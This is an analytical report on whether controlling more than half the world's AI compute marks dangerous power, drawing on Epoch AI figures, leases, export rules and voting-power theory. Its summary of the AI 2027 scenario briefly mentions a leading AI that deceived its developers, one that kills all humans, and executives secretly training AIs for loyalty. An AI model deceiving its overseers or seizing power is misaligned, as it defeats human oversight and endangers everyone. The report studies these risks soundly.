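# Majority control of world AI compute as a danger threshold

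## What is AI compute, and who holds it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to develop and run AI systems. It is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people, and a handful of companies own most of it. Some writers on AI and political power therefore track an actor's compute share, meaning its AI compute divided by a stated world total at a stated date. Under one proposal, called the majority threshold, a large market position becomes dangerous control when this share exceeds one half.

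Applying that threshold requires a way to count chips and a definition of what it means to hold them. The definition is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users of AI chips among AI developers, own almost none of the chips they use.

### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers in an enormous number of operations, most of which can run at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions more or less in turn. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once, with very fast memory to supply them with data. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for much AI work.

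Developers use the chips to train models and then to run them, which is called inference. In training, the chips run a model over a huge body of examples and adjust its numbers slightly after each batch to improve its outputs. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known training runs of its day. The chips in such a run have to exchange results constantly, so a slow group holds up the rest. In inference, the chips use the finished model to answer users' requests, and its numbers stay fixed. Inference does not need such tight synchronisation, as the technology site Tom's Hardware pointed out, so a mixed or ageing collection of chips is often good enough.

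Most AI chips can be used for either training or inference, and a developer can move them from one to the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Counting only training chips would therefore miss much of the compute a developer could use for training, since it could switch many of its other chips to training if it were willing to disappoint its customers.

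One reason to count chips, even though talent and algorithms also matter, is that chips are easier to count. They are expensive physical goods from a small number of sellers, and the sales leave traces. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds its totals from vendors' reported revenue, estimates of average prices and companies' own disclosures. Chips also use electricity, which allows a separate check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives two estimates of OpenAI's compute, one based on the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed and the other on its reported cloud bill. The estimates are within about 6% of each other for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the cloud-bill estimate is almost a third higher, so counting compute is still not easy. Even so, it is hard to think of a comparable pair of measurements for a research staff's talent.

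Compute can also be divided into shares that add up to one, because a chip that is busy with one company's work cannot do another's at the same moment. By contrast, two companies can fully use the same algorithm at the same time, and a researcher who changes jobs takes her knowledge along without her old colleagues losing theirs. It is unclear what half of the world's algorithms would be. Compute is not necessarily the most important input to AI, but people who worry about concentrated power may focus on it partly because it is the input they can divide.

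### A common unit

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres, has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations a second, about 0.66 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. At the end of 2025 Amazon had roughly 700,000 of these chips at Project Rainier, the Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. Multiplying by 0.66 gives about 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure is 470,000; the chip count used here is rounded. For the TPUv7, a recent chip of Google's own design, the factor is about 2.3, so each TPUv7 counts for about three and a half times as much as a Trainium2.

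The H100e unit measures chips' rated speed, not how much work they actually do. Chips also differ in memory and software stability. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is approximate and most accurate for training. An H100e of one make may be more useful than an H100e of another to someone who mainly runs finished models.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e of AI compute had been sold by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, and if the delay is about three months, about 16 million H100e were running at that point.

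### Owners and users

The owner of a chip holds title to it, while the user runs its own work on the chip and often rents it. Epoch AI estimates ownership and use separately, and its latest estimates of both are for the end of 2025.

The largest owners are the hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. In the table below, the figures for Google and China come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Meta's comes from the documentation for the user estimates. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are approximate, because longform.social read them off an Epoch AI chart.

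| Owner | AI compute owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | about 1 million | just over 5% |

No company owns close to half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

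The users' table is quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers five frontier developers, meaning companies or divisions that build the most capable general AI models. One of them, SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company, which was called xAI until his rocket company SpaceX bought it. The figures are central estimates with wide margins of error.

| User | AI compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of the 16 million running | Where the chips come from |
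|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% | Its parent company, perhaps with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% | Mostly its parent company |

Together the five used about 38% of the compute in operation. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to systems that choose which social media content and advertisements people see. The two tables cover overlapping sets of chips, so adding an entry from one to an entry from the other can count the same chips twice. For instance, the totals for Amazon and Google already include most of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e.

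Google's share of the world's AI compute could reasonably be reported as a quarter, about 14% or 10%, depending on what is counted. Google owned a quarter of the total. But it has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, and a large part of that half goes to outside customers. By Epoch AI's central guesses about the split, Google's own products and research used around two thirds of its running chips, or 2.3 million H100e, which is about 14% of the AI compute running worldwide. DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, accounted for 10%.

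It has since become harder to say who holds AI compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. By the middle of the year, SpaceX's two large data centres had reached about 1.4 million H100e, three and a half times what OpenAI was using eighteen months earlier. Since May, SpaceX has also rented some of its capacity to competitors. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to begin.

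### What each kind of holder can do

For the majority threshold, an actor is a person, company, government or alliance that can direct its compute by a single decision. Control is the power to decide what work the chips do and to change that decision later. The five hyperscalers together own 71% of the world's AI compute, but they count as five actors because no board or chief executive can put all five fleets to one job. DeepMind counts as part of Google because Google's management decides how many chips DeepMind gets.

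Control over compute comes in degrees. Holders can be compared by what each can do immediately, what it can do only by breaking a contract, and what it cannot do.

An owner can sell its chips, borrow against them, use any it has not leased out, and turn new customers away. The power to turn customers away already has some effect. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports, from a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. To take chips back from a tenant in the middle of a lease, the owner would have to break the lease. An owner also cannot use chips that are still in transit or waiting for power. On Epoch AI's central estimate, only 69% of Google's fleet was running at the end of 2025. An owner's claim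 to its chips can also be weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and notes that outside investors own part of some data centres and that others serve as collateral for loans.

A company that rents chips can switch them between training and inference without asking the owner each time, but it cannot sell them, keep them after the lease ends, or stop paying early without breaking the contract. A developer has less control when its models run on another company's cloud service. When Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, for example, the chips run OpenAI's models, but OpenAI may be unable to move them to research. Such an arrangement spreads a developer's models more than it adds to the compute the developer controls.

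The operator runs the building, including its power, cooling, network and locks. The owner and operator are often, but not always, the same company. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes a strategy in which Anthropic leases chips directly and has other firms run the facilities that house them. An operator can switch the machines off within minutes, but it cannot lawfully choose what the chips compute. Cutting off a paying customer without cause would breach the operator's contract, and running its own models on the customer's machines would be a more serious breach.

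Governments hold compute in a different sense, through law. They can use existing powers, such as refusing an export licence, and can pass new laws that override private contracts, but a legal order does not provide the staff or models needed to use a fleet of chips. The companies that design and manufacture chips have great influence over who gets new ones, but much less over chips they have already sold.

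Contracts matter a great deal in ordinary business. But people who propose the majority threshold have in mind an actor that might try to overpower everyone else, and such an actor may be willing to break a contract and pay damages. The outcome would then depend on who could act before a court did, which favours whoever physically controls the machines. But an owner that evicts one tenant alarms the others, and may lose the income that pays for the chips. Taking chips back from an AI developer also doesn't give the owner the developer's model, so the owner can use them to run AI only if it has a model of its own.

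### Whose share does Colossus 1 belong in?

The Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is somewhat hard to classify using these distinctions. xAI built it to train its Grok models. It contains about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, which count as one H100e each, and 30,000 of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips at about 2.5 each, for a total of 276,000 H100e. That is under 2% of the world total by any estimate, but it was half of the compute running at SpaceX's two Memphis sites at the end of 2025.

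On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported. So a frontier developer now rents an entire data centre from a direct competitor. Under the initial terms in SpaceX's share prospectus, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, and either party could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

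The terms have since tightened. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Anthropic disclosed in a 10 November filing that neither side can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After that, the 90 days' notice applies. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and puts the earliest lawful exits at the beginning of April and the end of May 2027.

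Colossus 1 can reasonably be counted as Anthropic's, because Anthropic decides what runs there and SpaceX cannot lawfully take it back for months. Anthropic also keeps ownership of its models and data, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware attributes the move partly to Colossus 1's mix of chip generations, which made it poor for training but workable for inference. If so, Colossus 1 would be less useful to SpaceX on its return than the figure of 276,000 H100e suggests.

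The case for SpaceX is that it holds title, runs the site, and can end the deal on short notice in an industry where five-year contracts are common. It also has its own models to run on the chips. Musk has also claimed, in posts that Willison quoted, that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Euronews (2026) noted that the press release included no such condition and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. If the contract does include it, and Musk decides what harms humanity, SpaceX has much more control over the site than the notice period implies. If it doesn't, Musk could still take the chips back, but doing so before the notice period ended would break the contract.

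Whether Colossus 1 counts as Anthropic's compute or SpaceX's depends on how far ahead one is looking. It counts as Anthropic's in an estimate of what Anthropic could train or serve this week, but as SpaceX's in an estimate of what SpaceX could command by the summer of 2027 if it chose to give notice. Epoch AI has estimates of both kinds, one assigning rented chips to the company that rents them out and the other to the developer that runs its work on them.

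From here on, this report states which kind of holding each share counts. Google's owner share at the end of 2025 was about 25% of all AI compute sold, and OpenAI's user share was about 11% of the compute that was running. Colossus 1 belongs in both SpaceX's owner share and Anthropic's user share, but no total may include it twice.

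## Who has proposed a fixed share as a danger line?

The majority threshold seems to circulate informally as a rule of thumb, with no clear author or standard text. A general web search found no paper, essay or official document arguing that control of AI compute becomes dangerous at half of the world's total. Such a search could easily miss a forum thread or a question on a forecasting site, so a written version may well exist.

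An informal idea is harder to test than a published one because each person who repeats it can fill in the details differently. Two people could agree that half is the line and still disagree about whether a growing company had reached it. A published proposal would normally give a fraction, a reason for choosing it, and the total it applies to. Ideally it would also specify whether to count the chips an actor owns or the chips that run its own work, since Google's share, for instance, is much larger by the first count.

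US export rules and two scenarios about the future specify fractions of compute. Two of the legal limits and one of the scenarios use exactly 50%. But a scenario may use a number because it fits the plot, and a regulator may choose one to control where chips end up, so these figures don't necessarily mean that anyone believes danger begins there.

### Warnings without a fraction

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced AI could leave a very small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours ranks this among the world's most pressing problems. One route it describes is an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which an actor has so much more skilled AI labour than anyone else that it can directly overpower a country, or even the rest of the world. It calls the necessary advantage "huge" but does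 not express it as a fraction.

As evidence that power is still fairly widely spread, 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. These figures don't imply that a country would become dangerous at 30%, or a company at 2%.

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, and their AIs soon surpass humans at every cognitive task. The authors conclude that an actor with total control over such AIs "could seize total power". They worry about whom the AIs obey, which you can't tell from a compute share. For example, they suggest that a few executives and security staff could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, which wouldn't change the company's compute share.

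Someone might still want to restate these worries in terms of compute, because an outsider can at least estimate how many chips a company has. Outsiders have no good way to check whom the company's AIs obey, or how much useful work they could do in a crisis. A compute threshold would then be a proxy for a gap in AI capability, and whoever proposed it would need to say how large a gap a given share produces.

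### The company with 60% of US compute

80,000 Hours illustrates its concern with a short invented story, which it warns is very stylised. In the story, a US company called Apex AI builds an AI in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

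By 2032 Apex plans to merge with Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60% of the compute used to train and run US AI systems. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the proposal is quietly dropped after the council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the US and cause an economic collapse. By 2035 the executives of Apex and Paradox could seize control of the council outright, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already steer its decisions.

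The 60% figure presumably helps explain why a president would want to intervene. But Apex has much of its power before the merger. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and are already subtly promoting its interests when the president objects. 80,000 Hours doesn't give the two companies' separate shares. If neither had passed half on its own, a government that waited for one company to pass half would have started to worry too late to do much about it.

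The total in this story is also smaller, because it covers only the compute used by US AI systems, so a company could hold more than half of it and still be well under half of the world's AI compute. Suppose US systems used 70% of the world's AI compute. A company with 60% of the US total would then have 42% of the world total (0.6 × 0.7). US systems would have to use about 83% of the world's AI compute for that company to reach half of the world total.

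### How the leading company reaches half in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the leading company, a fictional US firm called OpenBrain, reaches half of the world's AI compute with the government's help. Its main Chinese rival is called DeepCent. In August 2027, US companies together have 70% of world compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China has 10% and everyone else has 20%.

At this stage, consolidation is only a contingency plan. If the American lead came under threat, the White House could use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's US competitors and give them to OpenBrain. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors concede in a footnote that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the competitors' chief executives resisted, but add that the government might be able to buy them off.

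The scenario has two endings, and the president carries out the plan in the one where OpenBrain slows down. OpenBrain has found that its best AI was deceiving it and replaced it with a safer but less capable one, so DeepCent is catching up. In November 2027 the president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five leading US competitors and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. Their chief executives cooperate, accept token payments and get places in the new organisation. OpenBrain's share of world AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

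AI 2027 stops at 50% because that is the share of the world's AI compute the US government can easily bring together. The US as a whole has about 70%, but the other 20% sits in small clusters, runs critical applications, or would be too hard to collect and secure. If American data centres had been larger and fewer, the same plan might have given OpenBrain 60%. The figure is an estimate of how much compute a determined government could gather, not of how much would be dangerous. Taken literally, 50% is also just short of a majority.

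In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) limits the world total to chips that exceed both a minimum speed and a minimum speed for their size. He describes the cutoff as roughly a quarter of an H100's efficiency. He also separates owners from users, as Epoch AI does. OpenBrain's initial 20% is closer to a user share than an owner share, because the company has access to that compute through a collaboration with a large cloud provider.

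Dean forecast that the largest two or three AI companies would each have 15–20% of world compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% when he wrote. OpenBrain's 20% is at the top of what he expected from ordinary commercial growth. The other 30 percentage points it needs to reach half come from the state. A scenario is weak evidence, but this suggests that a sudden jump to half may be more likely to follow a political decision than strong sales.

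When OpenBrain has half the compute, the company is controlled by a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve changes to the document setting out how the AIs should behave. They can also read one another's conversations with the AIs, which is meant to stop any member from using the AIs to plot against the others. Some members of the committee in the scenario still fantasise about taking over the world. OpenBrain's compute share would be 50% whether the committee kept sharing power or one member seized it, even though these outcomes would be very different for everyone else.

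The authors emphasize the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent more than the share itself. OpenBrain has 50% of the compute and DeepCent, its main rival, has 10%, and China fears an insurmountable lead. At first the two companies' AIs are about equally capable. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, so even a fivefold advantage in compute takes time to produce a moderate lead.

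In the other ending, OpenBrain races ahead and its AI eventually kills all humans. The authors don't mention any consolidation of compute in their summary of that ending. If OpenBrain stayed near 20% on that path, someone watching only for a company to reach 50% would have had no warning. The consolidation to 50% happens in the ending the authors wrote as the more hopeful one.

Another episode in the scenario comes closer to an argument for a majority line. In July 2028 American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty under which both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can only run an AI built to enforce it. The two sides don't have to find every old chip, because once a "supermajority" of the chips in each country runs the treaty's AI, enough military and economic power is bound to the treaty that a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win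 a civil war at home.

A large share of chips matters here because the AIs running on them control enough real power to stop the rest. But this holds only if AIs already help run the armed forces and the factories. The authors don't say how large a supermajority would be, and they apply it to each country's own chips rather than to the world's. They also use the large share as a safeguard against attack, whereas under the majority threshold it counts as a threat.

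### Percentages in US export rules

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau wanted the largest clusters of AI chips to be in places with a low risk of theft, misuse or diversion to countries such as China. It also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

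The rule offered companies from the US and some allied countries a special status, Universal Validated End User, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out the limits they had to accept in return. A company with this status had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the US and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company headquartered in the US also had to keep at least 50% in the US.

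Under these limits, a US company with a million controlled chips had to keep at least 500,000 in the US and at least 750,000 in the US and partner countries combined. It could put up to 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to place all 250,000.

These percentages are shares of a company's own chips, so they didn't limit how many chips it could have. A company that owned every AI chip in the world could have complied by putting enough of them in the right countries. The 50% minimum would, if anything, have helped to concentrate compute in the US. To limit how much compute a country received, the bureau used a fixed quantity of chips for each country instead of a share of the world total.

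The percentages probably never constrained anyone. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a formal notice and a replacement. At the end of July, an unofficial copy of the regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), still contained the rule's list of favoured destinations, which were the US and eighteen others, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

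A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses 50% as a limit on exports. The bureau will consider some applications to sell chips to China and Macau case by case, where previously it would normally have refused them, if total shipments of a chip to China and Macau are no more than 50% of shipments of that chip to US customers and other conditions are met. The policy took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

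Under this limit, if US customers receive 100,000 units of a chip, buyers in China and Macau can receive up to 50,000, a third of the 150,000 units shipped to the three places together. The limit applies to each chip separately and does not count the chips that China makes for itself.

The reasoning behind the 2026 rule is nevertheless closer to the majority threshold than anything in the Diffusion Rule. The bureau says the conditions are partly meant to ensure that the destination country's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The worry is that one actor will have more compute than another. But the bureau wants to keep a rival behind the US, while someone who took the majority threshold seriously might be just as concerned about a large American lead.

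### What each fraction divides by

| Source | Fraction | Divided by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold, with no known original text | More than 50% | The world's AI compute, with the exact total left open | Warning line |
| 80,000 Hours | 60%, held by a merged company | Compute used to train and run US AI systems | Detail in a scenario |
| AI 2027, consolidation | 50%, up from 20%, held by OpenBrain | The world's AI-relevant compute | Detail in a scenario |
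| AI 2027, treaty | A "supermajority", with no figure | Each country's own chips | Safeguard in a scenario |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025 | At least 75% in the US and partner countries | One company's controlled chips | Legal limit on location, later abandoned |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025 | At most 7% in any other single country | One company's controlled chips | Legal limit on location, later abandoned |
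| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025 | At least 50% in the US, for US companies | One company's controlled chips | Legal limit on location, later abandoned |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026 | At most 50% | US shipments of the same chip | Legal limit on exports to China and Macau |

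## Why would half be the line?

An actor with more than half of the world's AI compute has more than everyone else put together. No smaller share guarantees that, so half is a natural place to look for the point at which nobody could stop the largest holder. The majority threshold has no standard text, so anyone who wants to test the argument for it has to reconstruct it first. A plausible version runs as follows:

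1. What AI can do for its holder rises with the holder's compute.
2. Rivals can pool their compute against the largest holder.
3. Nobody can outmatch an actor that has more compute than all its rivals together.
4. So the last check on the largest holder disappears when its share passes one half.

An actor with more than half of the world's compute has more than all its rivals combined. Suppose one actor has 46% and its three rivals have 24%, 18% and 12%. The leader has more than any two rivals combined, and only all three together, with 54%, can outmatch it. If the leader gained another five percentage points, the three together would have 49%. The leader would then have dominance, the ability to prevail over all rivals even if they combine against it.

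### Does more compute mean more capability?

Acquiring more chips can hardly make a developer less capable, because it can leave the extra ones idle. But the argument compares different actors, so it also assumes that they all turn compute into capability equally well. If they do, capability is the same rising function f of compute for everyone. An actor with share s then outperforms its combined rivals when f(s) > f(1 − s), which is true exactly when s is more than one half.

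This holds whether the returns to compute diminish quickly or slowly, as long as they never stop altogether. The most attractive feature of half as a threshold is probably that you can derive it without knowing much about how compute becomes capability.

How much an actor gains by crossing the line depends on the returns to compute. An actor with 51% has only 4% more compute than everyone else combined. If capability grew with the square root of compute, its lead in capability would be 2%. In *AI 2027*, even OpenBrain's fivefold advantage takes time to produce much of a lead. So an actor that has just passed half has roughly matched the rest of the world, but may still be far from able to overpower it. An actor with better software could match the rest of the world before reaching half.

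### Can rivals pool their compute?

SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google show that no technical or commercial rule stops a company from leasing out the chips it bought, even to a competitor.

A coalition against a leader would be harder to arrange than a lease. Many owners would have to commit their chips to one effort at about the same time, and most would lose customers by doing so. They would also need a model to run, and whichever member supplied the best one would gain considerable power over the others, who might consider that little better than the leader's dominance. Pooling chips would be easier for inference than for training, which needs tighter synchronisation.

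When the leader has close to half of the world's AI compute, a coalition against it needs almost all of the rest. Many of the owners might also have no quarrel with the leader and see no reason to join, since much of the world's AI compute does work that has little to do with frontier models. Half is where the last check disappears only if such a coalition is possible right up to that point. If rivals can't or won't combine, the check disappears at a smaller share.

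### Outmatched at what?

By definition, nobody can have more compute than a majority holder. But the argument depends on nobody being able to beat a majority holder in contests that people care about, such as a war, a struggle for control of a government, or a race to develop a decisive technology. That would be true only if compute decided the outcome and no other resource could make up for a shortage of it.

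Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, criticise a similar assumption in international relations, where scholars tend to treat the means of power as interchangeable. They argue that naval power has its own trade-offs. If a warship isn't a straightforward substitute for a tank, a chip is an even less obvious substitute for either. The majority holder of AI compute may face a country that has a tenth of the world's compute but also has nuclear weapons, and it may depend for electricity on a company with no compute.

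Courts, regulators, its own staff and the firms that make its chips could also check a majority holder, and none of them needs a rival stock of compute to do so. So the claim that the last check disappears at half assumes that these other checks have already failed or that AI has become powerful enough to defeat them. Either could happen, but an actor's share of compute doesn't show whether it has.

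### The argument as a vote

The argument has a precise version in the theory of weighted voting, where some voters have more votes than others. A voter's power is its chance of deciding the outcome, which can differ a lot from its share of the votes. *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) gives the example of three districts with 45, 45 and 10 votes, where a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two districts can pass a proposal and no district can do so alone, so the smallest has as much power as each of the others.

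The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures this kind of power. Imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose votes turn the coalition from losing to winning. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the equivalent formula for a voter i among n voters:

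power of i = sum of k! × (n − k − 1)! ÷ n!

The sum covers every losing coalition of k other voters that i would make winning by joining. k! counts the orders in which those k voters can arrive before i, and (n − k − 1)! counts the orders in which everyone else can arrive afterwards. In Weber's example, the second district to arrive is always pivotal, so each district's index is one third.

The case closest to the majority threshold is one large holder facing a great many tiny ones. Milnor and Shapley developed the theory of such voting games in *Values of Large Games II* (1978). They called the tiny voters an "ocean" to suggest that they had no order or cohesion. In *Values of Large Games, I*, from the same year, Shapiro and Shapley had proved that the large voters' power converges to a limit as the small voters' blocks shrink towards zero.

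To derive the limit for one large holder, give it a share s of the votes. The ocean has the remaining 1 − s, and a coalition wins when it reaches one half. Every voter joins at a random moment between 0 and 1. Because the small voters are so numerous, a fraction x of them will have joined by moment x, and together they will hold x(1 − s) of the votes. A large holder that arrives at moment x is pivotal if the coalition was losing before it came and wins with its votes:

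x(1 − s) < 1/2 ≤ x(1 − s) + s

Solving for x gives the range of moments at which the holder is pivotal:

(1/2 − s) ÷ (1 − s) ≤ x < (1/2) ÷ (1 − s)

When s is no more than one half, both ends of this range lie between 0 and 1. The holder is equally likely to arrive at any moment, so its power is the length of the range, s ÷ (1 − s). With a 30% share, for instance, it is pivotal if between about 29% and 71% of the small voters have joined before it, a range of about 43 percentage points. When s is above one half, the holder is pivotal whenever it arrives, so its power is 1.

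| Share of votes | Power against an ocean | Power gained from one more percentage point of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.028 |
| 45% | 0.82 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

In this model, a holder's power rises steeply well before their share of the votes reaches half. A holder with a third of the votes has half the power, and one with 49% has 96% of it. Power reaches its maximum at 50% without a jump, so anyone relying on the model for a warning would want that warning well before 50%.

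Outside of voting, the fraction s ÷ (1 − s) is also the proportion of everyone else's compute that a coalition must gather to match the leader. If the leader has 20%, the coalition needs a quarter of the remaining compute. If the leader has 45%, it needs 82%, and at 50% it needs all of it.

An ocean of small, separate holders is a poor model of rivals who can pool their compute, though. *Oceanic Games* (Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2019) points out that small holders who together have more than half of the resources still aren't "in control", because nothing organises them. If they merged into a single bloc, a leader's power would jump from none at a 49% share to all of it at 51%. The leader's power therefore changes suddenly at half only if its rivals unite. Otherwise, it grows steadily from much lower shares.

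Large rivals change the result again. In the examples that Leonardos and colleagues calculate, a holder with 40% has a power of 0.44 if one rival has 30% and an ocean of small holders has the rest. If the rival also has 40%, the holder's power drops to 0.25. Ownership of AI compute is closer to these examples than to an ocean, because the five hyperscalers own most of it. At the other extreme, Neyman (2001) explains in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* that power closely matches votes when every voter is small.

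### A rival index puts control even lower

The Banzhaf index, an alternative to the Shapley-Shubik index, treats every possible coalition as equally likely and counts those in which a voter is decisive. The two indices can differ greatly when one large holder faces many small voters. Petróczy calculates both for a holder with 20% of the votes. With 100 equal small voters, the Shapley-Shubik index is about 25% and the Banzhaf index is 74%. With 200 small voters, the Banzhaf index is 98%, and it approaches 100% as their number grows.

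The difference comes from how each index models the small voters. Under the Banzhaf index, each small voter in effect tosses a coin. Hundreds of coin tosses nearly always come out close to even, so the small voters' combined 80% splits into roughly 40% on each side, and the large holder's 20% decides the vote. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, every level of support among the small voters is equally likely, as though a shared mood influenced them all.

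*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) compared indices of voting power using share ownership in 444 large British companies. Leech based his standard of actual control on two sources. Berle and Means, in a study of American corporations, put the line for working control at about 20% of the votes, and the London Stock Exchange's rules put it at 30%. At the insurer Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22% and the next had 3.5%. The Shapley-Shubik index gave the largest shareholder about 28% of the power, while the Banzhaf index gave it at least 98%, much closer to what the standard would suggest.

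Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index badly understates the power of large shareholders. Weber had argued the opposite on theoretical grounds. He showed that under the Banzhaf index, a large holder facing an ocean of very small ones can sometimes gain power by giving up votes, which is an odd property for a measure of power.

For compute, which index fits better depends partly on whether smaller holders would react to a leader independently or together. A leader approaching half might well alarm them all at once, which is closer to what the Shapley-Shubik index assumes. But neither index supports the idea that a large holder is fairly harmless until it reaches half.

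A lower fixed share would not be a safe substitute for half, because a holder's power also depends on how the remaining shares are divided. Leech found that a 31% shareholder in the security company Securicor, which had no other large owners, had over 93% of the voting power by the Banzhaf index. A similar stake in Bulgin gave its holder less than 55%, because the second shareholder had 22%. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* makes the same criticism of a one-third ownership rule in Delaware, warning that a 22% holder among many small shareholders may be far more powerful than a 35% holder with several large, cohesive rivals.

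### Does anything play the part of majority rule?

A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes controls the whole decision because company law gives it to the majority and courts can make the minority comply. Without that rule, holding 50.1% would differ only slightly from holding 49.9%.

The voting rule also determines where the line falls. The International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors usually decides by simple majority, but Petróczy notes that some important decisions need 85% of the votes. When Leech wrote, the United States had about 18%, which was enough to block those decisions alone but far too little to pass one.

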